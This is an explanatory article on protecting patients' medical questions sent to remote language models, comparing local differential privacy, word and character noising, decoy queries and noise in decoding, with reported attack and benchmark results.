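# Protecting Patient Questions Sent to Language Models: Differential Privacy, Secure Multi-Party Computation and Encrypted Serving Compared

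## Who can read a patient's question sent to a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing. A user can then type in a question, and the program generates an answer one small piece at a time. Engineers call this use of a trained model "inference". The largest models need more memory and computing power than a phone or an office computer has, so most people use them over the internet, on machines that the model's provider owns or rents.

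Research on private inference seeks ways to get an answer from a remote model without handing over the question in readable form. It mainly uses four techniques. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to data. Secure multi-party computation splits a calculation among several computers so that none of them holds the data. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that it cannot decrypt. A trusted execution environment is an area of a chip that is meant to block access even by the machine's owner.

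OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT healthcare questions, and that over 5% of all ChatGPT messages concern healthcare. Clinicians also use remote models, for example to summarize a patient's history.

### From the patient's device to the provider's GPU and back

One example is a 43-year-old patient who teaches at the only school on a small island. She writes to a language model that she has acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder in which missed meals can set off attacks of severe pain. She says she takes givosiran, a monthly injection, for it and has hardly eaten since her husband moved out. She asks whether this could bring on an attack and what she should do. Her question is 128 tokens long and the answer is 200, where tokens are the words and parts of words that the model processes. In English, that is very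 roughly 100 words for the question and 150 for the answer.

The patient's phone encrypts her question with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Her internet company, or anyone tapping the line, gets only scrambled data, though its size and timing can still reveal something. This protection ends at the provider's server, which holds the key and decrypts the message. *SoK* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of privacy in medical language models, points out that the question is plain text from then on. The server passes it to a GPU, the type of chip that does the model's arithmetic, then encrypts the answer and sends it back.

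A copy of the patient's question stays in the chat history after the model answers. Tahera and colleagues also list error logs, monitoring traces and GPU memory as places where copies remain. An engineer who takes a snapshot of that memory while debugging could recover a whole conversation.

Encrypting the stored copies helps only in part. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), which announced a separate health space in the company's chatbot, promised encryption in transit and at rest, a further layer of encryption for health data, and no use of these conversations to train its foundation models. Encryption at rest should prevent someone who steals a disk from reading the conversations on it. But the model computes on decrypted text. According to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a syndicated Washington Post explainer, OpenAI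 and Anthropic "still have to see your question to answer it".

A provider's staff and contractors may read a patient's question. OpenAI's help page for its consumer services says that authorized staff and outside contractors may open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve the models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons. The page also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. They do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. Providers also study health chats in bulk. At Microsoft, Richardson,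 Schoenegger and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort more than 500,000 de-identified conversations by what people wanted to know and whom they were asking about.

Outsiders can read a patient's questions if a company carelessly exposes them or a court orders their disclosure. Chat & Ask AI, an app that claims more than 50 million users, left hundreds of millions of private messages exposed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) noted that health information in ChatGPT could be subpoenaed like anything else there. The largest known court-ordered disclosures involve people who had no part in the dispute. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that, in the copyright suit brought by the New York Times and other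 publishers against OpenAI, a federal judge upheld an order to turn over 20 million chat logs and rejected the company's privacy objection. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes a later order for 88 million output logs.

Requests aimed at one person are much rarer, though growing. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) report in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year before. They also found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. In many of these, the police or the opposing side took the log from the user's own phone or computer, which protecting the server cannot prevent.

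### Why removing the name is not enough

The patient, or a hospital acting for her, could remove names before sending anything. Software for this has existed for two decades, but its quality varies widely between sets of notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a neural network that found only 39% of the names in nursing notes unlike those it had trained on, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), language models with prompts fitted to one institution found patient identifiers that both the de-identification software and the reference annotations used to grade it had missed.

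The teacher's question contains no name, but the combination of details in it can identify her. Suppose that her disorder affects one person in 100,000 and that her country has ten million people, which makes about 100 patients. Some 50 are women, and perhaps seven of those are in their forties. If one woman in thirty at that age teaches in a school, the expected number of matches is about a quarter of a person, so whoever finds a match has very probably found her. This estimate leaves out the island, which would narrow the search further. Tahera and colleagues call such details quasi-identifiers (their examples are age, location, ethnicity and rare conditions) and warn that an attacker can link them with insurance claims, leaked registries or data from earlier hospital breaches. If she is logged in, the provider can identify her from her account.

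Hospitals that release data for research make this kind of linkage harder by shortening postal codes or merging rare diagnoses into broader groups. That works poorly for a question like hers, because the answer depends on the detail that identifies her. She can leave out the island and the school without affecting the answer, but if she writes "a metabolic disorder" instead of "porphyria", the model has no basis for a warning about missed meals.

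An attacker's success rate against a single short question is harder to estimate. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) develops attacks on sanitized text, but tests them on a benchmark of court judgments and on Wikipedia articles, so its results apply only by analogy to a hundred words from a patient.

### Running the model locally

A patient could avoid the remote server by running a model on her own computer. Her question would never leave the machine, which makes this the baseline for every other method. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) name two limits in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*. The patient needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and a provider may not release them. She also needs hardware that can run the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140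 gigabytes before it processes any text.

A hospital can better afford to run a model locally than a patient can, and data use agreements and internal policy often forbid it from sending notes to a hosted model. Questions sent to the hospital's own server are still exposed, because the IT staff who run it can access the same logs and memory snapshots that a cloud provider's engineers could. Tahera and colleagues consider such insiders the most persistent risk during inference, because their access is part of normal work and rarely sets off an alarm.

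### What the model computes

Anyone who wants to use a large remote model and keep their question private has to protect the computation itself, and the overhead depends on the kinds of arithmetic involved. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which Lim and colleagues break down as follows.

Software first cuts the text into tokens and looks each one up in an embedding table, which assigns it a list of numbers. The teacher's question becomes a matrix *X* with 128 rows, one per token. Encrypted inference systems generally run this step on the user's device. The lookup doesn't hide the question, because anyone with the table can convert the numbers back into words.

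The matrix then passes through a stack of layers. In each, the model multiplies *X* by three weight matrices to get *Q*, *K* and *V* (queries, keys and values) and computes

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

where *d* is the length of a key. The product *QK*ᵀ gives each pair of tokens a score for how relevant one is to the other, so that "eaten" can draw on "porphyria" many words earlier. Softmax turns the scores *x*₁, *x*₂, … for one token into positive weights that add up to 1, by the formula e^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*x*ⱼ). Several such calculations, called heads, run side by side. A feed-forward network follows, which treats each row separately: one matrix multiplication, then the function GELU(*x*) = *x*·Φ(*x*), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then a second multiplication. (Many newer models use a similar function, SiLU.) After the attention step and again after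 the feed-forward step, the model normalizes each row by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

Cryptographic methods handle the additions and multiplications in matrix multiplication fairly directly, but multiplying the question by the model's weights is easier than attention, where both factors come from the private question. The nonlinear layers (softmax, GELU and normalization) need exponentials, divisions and square roots, which make protected inference slow.

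The model generates the answer in two phases, prefill and decoding. In prefill it processes all 128 tokens at once. Each head in each layer computes a grid of 128 × 128, or 16,384, scores, and a text-generating model then blanks out the scores that link a token to later ones. Prefill ends with a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses these to draw the first token of the answer. Decoding produces the other 199 tokens, each with one pass through all the layers. The model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, so each head computes only one new row of scores per pass, with 129 scores in the first pass and 327 in the last. Each pass needs the token from the previous one, so the passes must run in sequence. A protection that adds one second to every pass, including prefill, would add 200 seconds to the teacher's wait. The cache also needs protecting,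 because someone who obtains it may be able to reconstruct the conversation.

### What a method may protect

Besides the patient's question, the model's weights and patient records also need protection. The provider wants to keep its weights from users, so it doesn't send them the model. A hospital's assistant may look up patient records and add them to the prompt, and those records must be kept from any reader of the answer who has no right to them. Patients whose records were used in training may also be at risk, because a later user can probe the model's answers for signs that it learned from a particular group. If the disease is rare and the hospital small, that can come close to identifying individual patients.

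*Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard under which only the client can read the prompt and the completion. The completion matters as much as the prompt, because an answer that advises eating carbohydrates regularly because of porphyria reveals the diagnosis just as the question did.

Cryptography can meet this standard, but it hides only the inputs and intermediate steps of a computation. It does not limit what the result reveals to the person entitled to read it. Suppose two hospitals use a flawless protocol to add up their porphyria patients, and the total is nine. The hospital with eight of them then knows that the other has one. Similarly, the teacher could decrypt an answer that no one else can read and find a detail from another patient's record that the model had memorized in training.

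Differential privacy works on that other side, on what a release reveals. A randomized procedure *M* satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any two inputs *D* and *D*′ that differ in one protected item, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

With ε = 0.1, the presence of the item can raise the probability of an output by at most about 11%. With ε = 1 it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7, and with ε = 10 by up to about 22,000, which is a very weak formal guarantee. The protection also depends on what counts as the item, which may be one word, a whole question or everything in a patient's record. Noise added in training protects the people in the training data but not the teacher's question, which the server still receives as she typed it. Noise would protect her question only if her own device added it before sending.

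### Semi-honest, malicious and colluding parties

Cryptographers state a guarantee against a type of opponent, defined by its behavior. A semi-honest party follows the protocol correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles, like a provider that runs the model as agreed and keeps all its logs. A malicious party may do anything, such as sending false values during a calculation to see how the others' replies change. Protecting against malicious parties takes more work because the protocol has to include checks that each party did its step correctly.

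When several servers each hold a random-looking piece of the question, a protocol may be secure as long as they do not pool their pieces, and fail completely once they do. Two servers that follow every rule of the protocol can still collude by comparing their pieces afterwards. The pieces can also end up in the same place without any bad intent, if one company owns both machines or a court orders both operators to hand over what they hold.

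## Adding noise to the patient's question before it is sent

The teacher's phone could alter her question at random before encrypting and sending it. The provider, and anyone who later got hold of its copies, would see only the altered version. Most of these methods work with any chatbot, because the provider doesn't have to change its model. The drawback is that the model has to answer the altered question instead of the original.

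### The guarantee on the patient's own device

Differential privacy has several versions, which differ in who adds the noise and which inputs they compare. The version given earlier, which many systems relax by adding a small failure probability δ to the right-hand side, suits a hospital that holds thousands of records and publishes a statistic about them. The teacher wants to hide a single question from the very party that receives it, so the noise has to come from her own phone. The guarantee for this case is local differential privacy, which Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, define as follows. For any two inputs *x* and *x*′ and any output *z*,

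Pr[*M*(*x*) = *z*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *z*].

The privacy guarantee must hold for any two inputs, which is a demanding condition. If the protected item is a whole question and ε is small, a patient's question about porphyria and a question about a sprained ankle must have nearly the same chance of producing any given text, so the text sent to the model contains little information about the original question.

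Designers of text systems therefore mostly use a distance-based version, metric differential privacy:

Pr[*M*(*x*) = *z*] ≤ e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)) · Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *z*].

Here *d* is usually the distance between two words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for them. Words with related meanings tend to lie close together, so the provider has trouble telling porphyria from another metabolic disease but may well learn that the question isn't about an ankle. The unit of distance depends on the embedding table, so an ε of 3 may not mean the same thing in two different systems.

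### One diagnosis under randomized response

The simplest mechanism that satisfies the local definition is *k*-ary randomized response. Suppose that the phone has a list of *k* diagnoses. It reports the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + *k* − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others, all with equal chances of 1 / (e^ε + *k* − 1). The ratio of the two probabilities is exactly e^ε. (*MedPriv-Bench* (2026) applies the same formula to the words of the answer.)

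With 1,000 candidate diagnoses, the true one is sent unchanged about 0.3% of the time at ε = 1, 13% at ε = 5 and 96% at ε = 10. If the provider considered all 1,000 equally likely beforehand, these are also the chances that the diagnosis it receives is the true one. At ε = 10, a patient with porphyria can be 22,026 times as likely to send "porphyria" as a patient with any other given disease.

The provider sees the right diagnosis exactly as often as the model does, so no value of ε can make the teacher's answers more accurate without also exposing her more. At ε = 5 she would get an answer about the wrong disease 87% of the time, and at ε = 10 she would have almost no protection.

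### How the budget adds up

A question has many words, and their budgets add up. If the phone releases one item with budget ε₁ and another with ε₂, the pair has a budget of ε₁ + ε₂, so a question of 100 words at ε = 1 each costs 100. The bound e^100 has 44 digits and rules out practically nothing. Meisenbacher and colleagues did this sum for posts from a mental-health forum, which average 305 words. Budgets of 1, 2 and 3 per word, values that the designers of a well-known method had tested, came to 304, 609 and 914 per post. (Under metric differential privacy the distances enter the sum as well.)

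The phone could instead fix the total privacy budget (epsilon) and divide it equally among the words. A total of 10 leaves 0.1 for each of 100 words. Randomized response over 1,000 candidates would then keep each word with a probability of 0.11%, compared with 0.10% if it picked words uniformly at random.

Each follow-up question uses up more of the privacy budget. A user who gets a useless answer may be tempted to resend the prompt with less and less noise, which *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions* (2024) calls simple but insecure. Even if the noise level stays the same, a provider can combine the versions to infer more about the original, much as one averages repeated measurements. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured this on synthetic firms that kept asking about the same confidential prices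 and costs. With one disguising method, which has no formal ε, an attacker recovered 25% of profit margins from a single prompt and 59% from 16 linked ones. When a firm reused the same disguise for all its prompts instead of drawing a new one each time, recovery was 29 percentage points lower. Software that collects usage statistics from phones likewise draws the noise for an unchanged value only once. For a patient with a chronic illness, however, this means that if the phone once replaces "porphyria" with "psoriasis", every later answer will be about psoriasis too.

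### Replacing words with near neighbors

SanText, a method from 2021, replaces each word with one drawn at random from a vocabulary. It replaces *x* with *y* with probability proportional to exp(−ε·*d*(*x*, *y*)/2), where *d* is the distance between the two words, so closer words are more likely to be chosen. Changing the original word from *x* to *x*′ changes each of these terms by a factor of at most e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)/2), and changes their sum, which normalizes them into probabilities, by at most the same factor. The probability of any output therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x*′)), which is the metric privacy guarantee. An older approach adds random noise to the word's embedding and then picks the word nearest to the result. Both methods protect each word separately, and the noised text has as many words as the original, so it reveals the original's length.

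The larger the vocabulary, the less likely the true word is to be kept. If ε = 3 and 999 other words lie at distance 2, each has only 5% of the true word's weight, but together they outweigh it 50 to 1, so the true word is kept 2% of the time. CusText (2023) gives each word its own short list of replacements. With 20 words on the list and the same distances, the true word would be kept about half the time, but the provider would know that the original was one of those 20.

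The best medical evidence comes from *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), which added noise to hospital admission notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records without names. It compared SanText with DP-MLM, which hides one word at a time, uses a small language model to score possible replacements, and draws one at random according to the scores. *DP-IPI* then trained classifiers on the noised notes to predict diagnoses, procedures, death in hospital and length of stay.

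In the privacy test, a language model wrote a short biography of each patient from the original note, and an attacker was trained to recognize patients by these biographies. The attacker then had to match biographies written from the noised notes to either 50 or 500 patients. Prediction scores in the table are areas under the ROC curve, where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Noise added | ε per token | Procedures | Death in hospital | Identified among 500 | Identified among 50 |
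|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (names already removed) | – | 80.1 | 76.1 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| SanText, whole note | 0.1 | 56.3 | 52.1 | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| SanText, whole note | 3 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| DP-MLM, whole note | 25 | 66.9 | 66.8 | 10.0% | 26.8% |
| DP-MLM, whole note | 100 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 16.0% | 28.8% |
| DP-MLM, indirect identifiers only | 25 | 80.1 | 75.4 | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| DP-MLM, indirect identifiers only | 100 | 80.4 | 75.7 | 12.8% | 26.8% |

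SanText reduced the attacker almost to guessing, which would succeed 0.2% of the time among 500 patients and 2% among 50. It also reduced diagnosis prediction almost to guessing, with a score of about 51. DP-MLM preserved more of the medical content, but its budgets of 25 to 100 per token are far too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. At ε = 25, the permitted ratio between output probabilities is about 72 billion. Any protection DP-MLM gave was tested only against this attacker, and a better one might succeed more often.

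These errors can be dangerous in ways that a score does not show. In Baroud and colleagues' example of a made-up patient file, noise turned "methadone", a treatment for opioid addiction, into "meth". *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) also warns that differential privacy may replace a medication with a similar drug. A patient who reads only the answer may not notice that it is about a different medicine.

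### Adding noise only to what identifies the patient

Most words in a medical note identify nobody, so adding noise to all of them is arguably wasteful. Baroud and colleagues' own method, DP-IPI, uses a detector to mark indirect identifiers, such as family circumstances, occupation, hospital names and relative dates, and adds noise only to the marked words. In the made-up file, this changed 19 tokens instead of 94. Predictions stayed close to those from the original notes, and the attacker did no better than against notes that DP-MLM had noised throughout (last two rows of the table).

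This makes a good case for selective noise in hospital notes, but a less convincing one for the teacher. In tests, the detector found 94% of the marked words overall but only 37% of those describing particular circumstances, the category that might cover a husband who has moved out. The words it does find can also matter medically. In the same made-up file, the selective method changed "Tobacco 1ppd x 30 years" (a pack a day) to "Alcohol 1ppd x 50 months", erasing a thirty-year smoking history.

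Her diagnosis is harder to protect, because "porphyria" is the most identifying word she writes and the answer depends on it. The detector's categories don't include diagnoses, so the word would reach the provider unchanged. A provider that knows her from her account would then learn what she wants to hide. Selective noise protects her better against an outsider who finds the text and tries to work out who wrote it.

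The same conflict arises in other designs. STAMP, a method that *ReCast* (2026) describes, sets each word's privacy budget by how sensitive the word is and how much the task needs it, but "porphyria" would rank high on both. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) uses questions from the US medical licensing exam and notes that it is hard to hide identifying medical facts while keeping what the diagnosis requires. Its instructions allow a vaguer term, such as "gland" for "lymph node", only where this doesn't reduce medical accuracy.

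Numbers are easier to protect with noise, because the answer is often still useful despite a small error in them. *Prϵϵmpt* (Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025) encrypts items for which the model needs only the format, such as a social security number, and adds metric noise to values such as age. Advice for a woman of 46 would serve the teacher, who is 43, just as well. The privacy guarantee also depends on the code. Li and colleagues examined the released functions for amounts of money and found that the program sets the range of possible outputs based on the true value. A true value of 99 can produce an output of 2 but 100 cannot, so no finite ε holds for that pair.

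### Paraphrases and misspellings

A paraphrase can hide a patient's style and word order as well as individual words. DP-Prompt (2023) uses a small model on the user's own device to rewrite the text, and adds noise by choosing each token at random. The model limits the candidate tokens' scores to a fixed range of width *B*, divides them by a temperature *T*, and samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled score. Changing the original text can change each score by at most *B*, so each token adds 2*B*/*T* to ε, the bound on privacy loss. With *B* = 10 and *T* = 1, that is 20 per token, or 2,560 for a paraphrase as long as the teacher's question. A higher temperature lowers ε but makes the paraphrase more likely to stray from the original meaning.

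*SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares DP-Prompt with other methods on multiple-choice business questions. GPT-4o mini reached an F1 score (a measure of correct answers, maximum 1) of 0.85 on the original questions. With privacy budgets between 1 and 5, it scored 0.50 to 0.53 after DP-Prompt, 0.51 to 0.63 after CusText and 0.38 to 0.41 after RanText, another word-replacement method. Results on a medical exam could differ, but losses this large give little reason to expect better ones.

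Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026) instead add noise to individual characters in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*. Their program uses randomized response, which either keeps a character or replaces it with another chosen at random from the 94 printable characters. The remote model then repairs the text before working on it. They expect the model to repair common words from context but fail on rare ones such as surnames. For example, "Pje2\$e c4pq a d&ctBr" is still readable as a request to call a doctor, but "Ch%r\$y" could be Cherry, Charly or Sherry.

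One test of this method used 1,304 medical records from 296 patients and treated names, places, phone numbers and record numbers as the sensitive words. At ε = 5.5 per character, GPT-4o mini restored 18% of the sensitive words and 70% of the others. Summaries of the restored records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals, as measured by embedding similarity, which doesn't show whether drugs and doses were preserved. The usable range of ε is narrow, because the model restored almost nothing below 4 and restored 64% of the sensitive words at 6.5.

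At ε = 5.5 a character survives 72% of the time, so "porphyria" would lose two or three of its nine letters. The privacy budget for the whole word is 49.5. A good model could probably still read it, especially next to the name of her drug. But the model that repairs the text belongs to the provider, so the provider can read every medical term that the model restores well enough to answer the question. The method hides names from a reader who has only the text, but Batan Arachchige and colleagues concede that a reader with a patient list can check which name fits the surviving letters. They also advise setting ε with a strong model in mind, but the two models they tested are well behind the current ones.

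### Hiding the question among others

The teacher's phone can send the real question along with several decoys, keep track of which is real, and discard the answers to the rest. The real question may then be sent almost unchanged, and the provider has to guess which one it is.

*Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) splits a question into an opening and an ending. The phone adds metric noise to the opening, and a small model on the phone writes *k* false endings to go with it. The phone adds noise to all the endings, shuffles them and stores the position of the real one. By the paper's analysis, the privacy loss of the ending is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of candidate endings, so halving the loss takes about four times as many candidates.

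None of their tests used medical data. Of 1,000 real chatbot queries, 500 had checkable answers, and Qwen3-32B got 72.6% of those right both without the protection and with it at ε = 3. Versions of CusText and SanText that add noise only to selected words scored 44% and 40%. The identical scores with and without protection suggest that the noise barely altered the real questions and that the dummies provided most of the protection. GPT-4o mini, acting as the attacker, picked out the real query 23% of the time among ten candidates and 10% of the time among thirty, about two to three times the rate of guessing. It also recovered about half of the words in the query, however many dummies there were.

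All candidates share the same opening, so if the teacher begins with her porphyria, the dummies can't hide it. The phone can treat the entire question as the ending, but the server then has to do more work. The analysis also doesn't cover conversations. If she asks about porphyria again next week among fresh dummies, the recurring topic is probably hers.

Mai and colleagues pool the requests of many users through an intermediary. The teacher would mark "porphyria" as private and supply alternatives such as migraine, epilepsy and gout. Her device encrypts the true word so that only the provider can decrypt it, and sends it to the intermediary with the rest of the question unencrypted. The intermediary groups requests with the same wording, adds versions with other diseases, discards implausible ones and passes on the shuffled batch. The provider reads every version but doesn't learn who sent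 which. It masks each answer with random numbers that only it and the user can generate, so the intermediary can't read the answers it passes back.

The protection barely reduces accuracy, because the real question is always in the batch. On a set of medical questions, GPT-4o mini scored 8.58 with the protection and 8.60 without it, as graded by GPT-4o on a scale from 1 to 10. When users first simplified their questions, which makes their wording more likely to match someone else's, the score fell to 8.28. The teacher would need that step, since few other people are writing about a husband, a monthly injection and missed meals.

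The formal guarantee is weaker than ordinary differential privacy because it covers only a swap of the private detail for one of the plausible alternatives. In attacks on the business questions, classifiers scored at most 63% at distinguishing real prompts from invented ones, compared with around 80% when the intermediary skipped the plausibility check. The protection also assumes that the intermediary and the provider don't share information, since together they could link the decrypted word to the user who sent it.

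### Undoing the noise

An attacker who knows the method can work backwards from the noised text. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, derive the best possible strategy from Bayes' rule. For a noised word *y* in a noised context *c*, the attacker picks the original *x* that maximizes

Pr(*y* | *x*) · Pr(*x*) · Pr(*c* | *x*, *y*).

The first factor comes from the published algorithm and the second from how common the word is. The third measures how well the surrounding text fits the word, and Tong and colleagues estimate it with a small language model trained on about 1,000 similar sentences. The attack recovered half of the sensitive words in a set of film reviews protected by a version of CusText at ε = 4. It also recovered personal names from restaurant and shop reviews.

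Context would make the teacher's disease easy to identify. If her phone changes "porphyria" to "anemia" but leaves "givosiran" alone, the drug still reveals the disease, because doctors prescribe it for acute porphyria. Her phone would have to add noise to both words, and the missed meals would still be a clue.

Large language models can carry out such attacks without special training. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, gave models a few example pairs of noised and original texts, and the models could then match other noised texts to their originals. Those originals were in the models' training data, so the result applies less directly to a question someone has just typed.

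Meisenbacher and colleagues found that repairing noised text with a language model can make its author harder to identify, but can also remove information about the author's illness. They trained an attacker on noised reviews by ten authors. It correctly named the author of 83% to 86% of the reviews noised with SanText, against 95% of the originals. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the noised reviews into fluent English, the rate fell to between 69% and 77%, presumably because the rewriting removed traces of personal style. A patient's device could do this rewriting before sending a question. However, a classifier that sorted the mental-health posts by condition, such as depression or anxiety, scored 72% on the originals, 61% to 65% after SanText and only 52% to 56% after the rewriting.

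### Delay

Adding noise takes little time. Baroud and colleagues needed 73 seconds to add noise to the full text of 100 hospital notes and 49 seconds to add it only to the identifiers, which is less than a second per note in both cases. Adding noise by misspelling a question requires only a random draw for each character.

Dummies require more computation. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a small model wrote nine false endings in 0.8 seconds. The server can process a shared opening once and reuse its KV cache for every candidate. With 24 dummies and 1,024-token inputs, this cut the computation from 3.9 seconds to 1.0 when the opening made up four-fifths of the text. Answering the dummies also adds to the cost. With nine dummies, the provider would write ten answers for the teacher's question, or 2,000 tokens instead of 200.

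Pooling spreads that expense over many users, which Mai and colleagues estimate costs up to 5.6 times less than having each user pay for their own dummies. The plausibility check took up to 2.1 seconds per group of requests with the smaller of two filter models and up to 6.2 seconds with the larger. The teacher would also have to wait for the intermediary to collect enough similar questions.

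## Adding noise to the answer or to the training data

The teacher's phone can alter the questions she sends, but it can't control the records her hospital keeps. Suppose the hospital runs an assistant that looks up similar past cases and adds them to the prompt. Another patient asks it about unexplained stomach pain, and the software retrieves the teacher's record. The server is allowed to hold this record and needs it for the answer, so there is no point in hiding it from the server. But the answer might mention an island schoolteacher whose attacks began when her husband moved out, and a neighbor would recognize her from that without seeing her name.

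The hospital can add noise while the model writes an answer, which limits what the answer reveals about the records in the prompt. It can also add noise during training, which limits what the model retains from any one patient's record. Either way, the server receives every question as the user typed it.

### Noise in the choice of each token

At each step of decoding, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. *MedPriv-Bench* tests a mechanism that takes the *K* highest-scoring tokens and identifies the one the model would normally write next. It then applies the same randomized response that a phone could apply to a list of diagnoses, either keeping that token or replacing it with one of the others at random. The model computes the next list from the altered text, so it can sometimes recover from a random replacement.

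With five candidates and ε = 2 per token, the preferred token appears in the answer 65% of the time. The ε values add up across tokens, so a 100-token answer has a total ε of 200. The teacher's 200-token answer would have a total ε of 400, and about 70 of its tokens would be replaced.

### When the candidate list comes from the record

The privacy budget covers only the choice among the listed tokens. The list also depends on the private record, and randomized response does not hide that dependence.

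Suppose the assistant has written "Pain like this can come from". Without the teacher's record in the prompt, the five candidates might be the opening tokens of common causes such as gallstones and ulcers. With her record, "porphyria" (treated as one token) might make the list. At ε = 2 it then has at least an 8.8% chance of appearing, even if the model prefers another word, compared with zero without her record. No finite ε bounds the ratio of those two probabilities, so the 200 or 400 is not even a weak guarantee for the facts in her record. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025) point out in *InvisibleInk* that any top-*k* list computed from private text has this flaw, because a token that drops off the list causes an infinite privacy loss.

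Their remedy is to compute the list without any patient's record. They extend it slightly, by about ten tokens, so that it includes every token that a record could have lifted into the top *k*. The model then scores the tokens again with each of *B* records in turn. The software cuts each record's effect on a score to the range from −*C* to *C* and averages the effects, so one record can shift a score by at most *C*/*B*. An answer of *T* tokens at temperature τ has a total privacy loss of

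ρ = *T* *C*² / (2 *B*² τ²),

where ρ is another measure of privacy loss that converts to ε and δ.

This works when many records contribute to one text, but poorly when the answer depends on a single patient. For 200 tokens generated from one record, with a total ε of 10, a δ of one in a million and a temperature of 1, *C* is about 0.12. The record could raise or lower a token's weight by only about an eighth, so the answer would read much as if the model had never seen the record.

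The gain was modest even with more records. Vinod and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial discharge summaries at ε = 10 and scored their resemblance to real ones. The summaries scored 71 to 74 out of 100 with 8 to 16 model passes per token, compared with 68.6 when the model was given no records.

### How much medical answers leak

The main evidence on noise in medical answers comes from *MedPriv-Bench*, which measures both leakage and usefulness. To build the benchmark, a language model inserted invented sensitive facts into published case reports. These facts concerned stigmatized behavior such as drug use, mental illness, social hardship, or details that could identify someone, such as a family's home in a remote island village. The model then wrote a question that such a fact would help to answer, without asking for the fact itself. It also wrote a discreet reference answer with a five-point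 scoring list. For a patient who lives in a car and can't refrigerate his injections, the reference answer recommends attention to "safe medication storage".

The benchmark has 2,938 such cases, 738 of them in the test set. Nurses and nursing research students reviewed a fifth of the cases. The paper reports nine models, but its results list eight. Without protection, the models leaked 57% to 97% of the inserted facts.

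| Model | Protection | Usefulness (of 5) | Facts leaked | Answers with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-8B | None | 3.87 | 72.8% | 85.5% |
| Med42-v2-8B | Privacy instruction | 3.71 | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Med42-v2-8B | Noise in decoding | 3.03 | 20.5% | 31.3% |
| Med42-v2-8B | Fine-tuning | 4.25 | 38.9% | 50.5% |
| Llama3-70B | None | 4.19 | 72.9% | 86.3% |
| Llama3-70B | Noise in decoding | 2.96 | 20.8% | 30.5% |
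| Llama3-70B | Fine-tuning | 4.33 | 42.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | Privacy instruction | 4.88 | 42.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | Instruction and 100-word limit | 4.53 | – | 14.8% |

Noise reduced leakage most, but it lowered the usefulness score of Med42-v2-8B, a small medical model, by more than a fifth. The appendix gives ε = 1 and *K* = 20 as an example setting but does not link it to these scores. At that setting, the noise leaves the preferred token in place only 12.5% of the time, or about 25 times in a 200-token answer. Such text seems unlikely to earn three points out of five, so the scores may come from a setting with less noise.

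Further training (fine-tuning) on 885 of the discreet reference answers made both models more useful, and they leaked fewer facts. Fine-tuning offers no formal privacy guarantee, and part of the gain in usefulness may come from learning a style of answer that scores well on the scoring lists. The 38.9% leak rate is from the best of three training runs with different random seeds. Averaged over the three runs, the fine-tuned Med42-v2-8B leaked 46.5% of facts and scored 4.12.

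Limiting GPT-5-nano's answers to 100 words cut the share with a leak from 54.6% to 14.8% and lowered their usefulness score by only 0.35 points. Raising the limit to 300 and then 500 words increased both usefulness and leakage. Showing the model more of the record had less effect, which suggests that long-winded answers cause much of the leakage. A hospital can impose a word limit on any model without extra computation.

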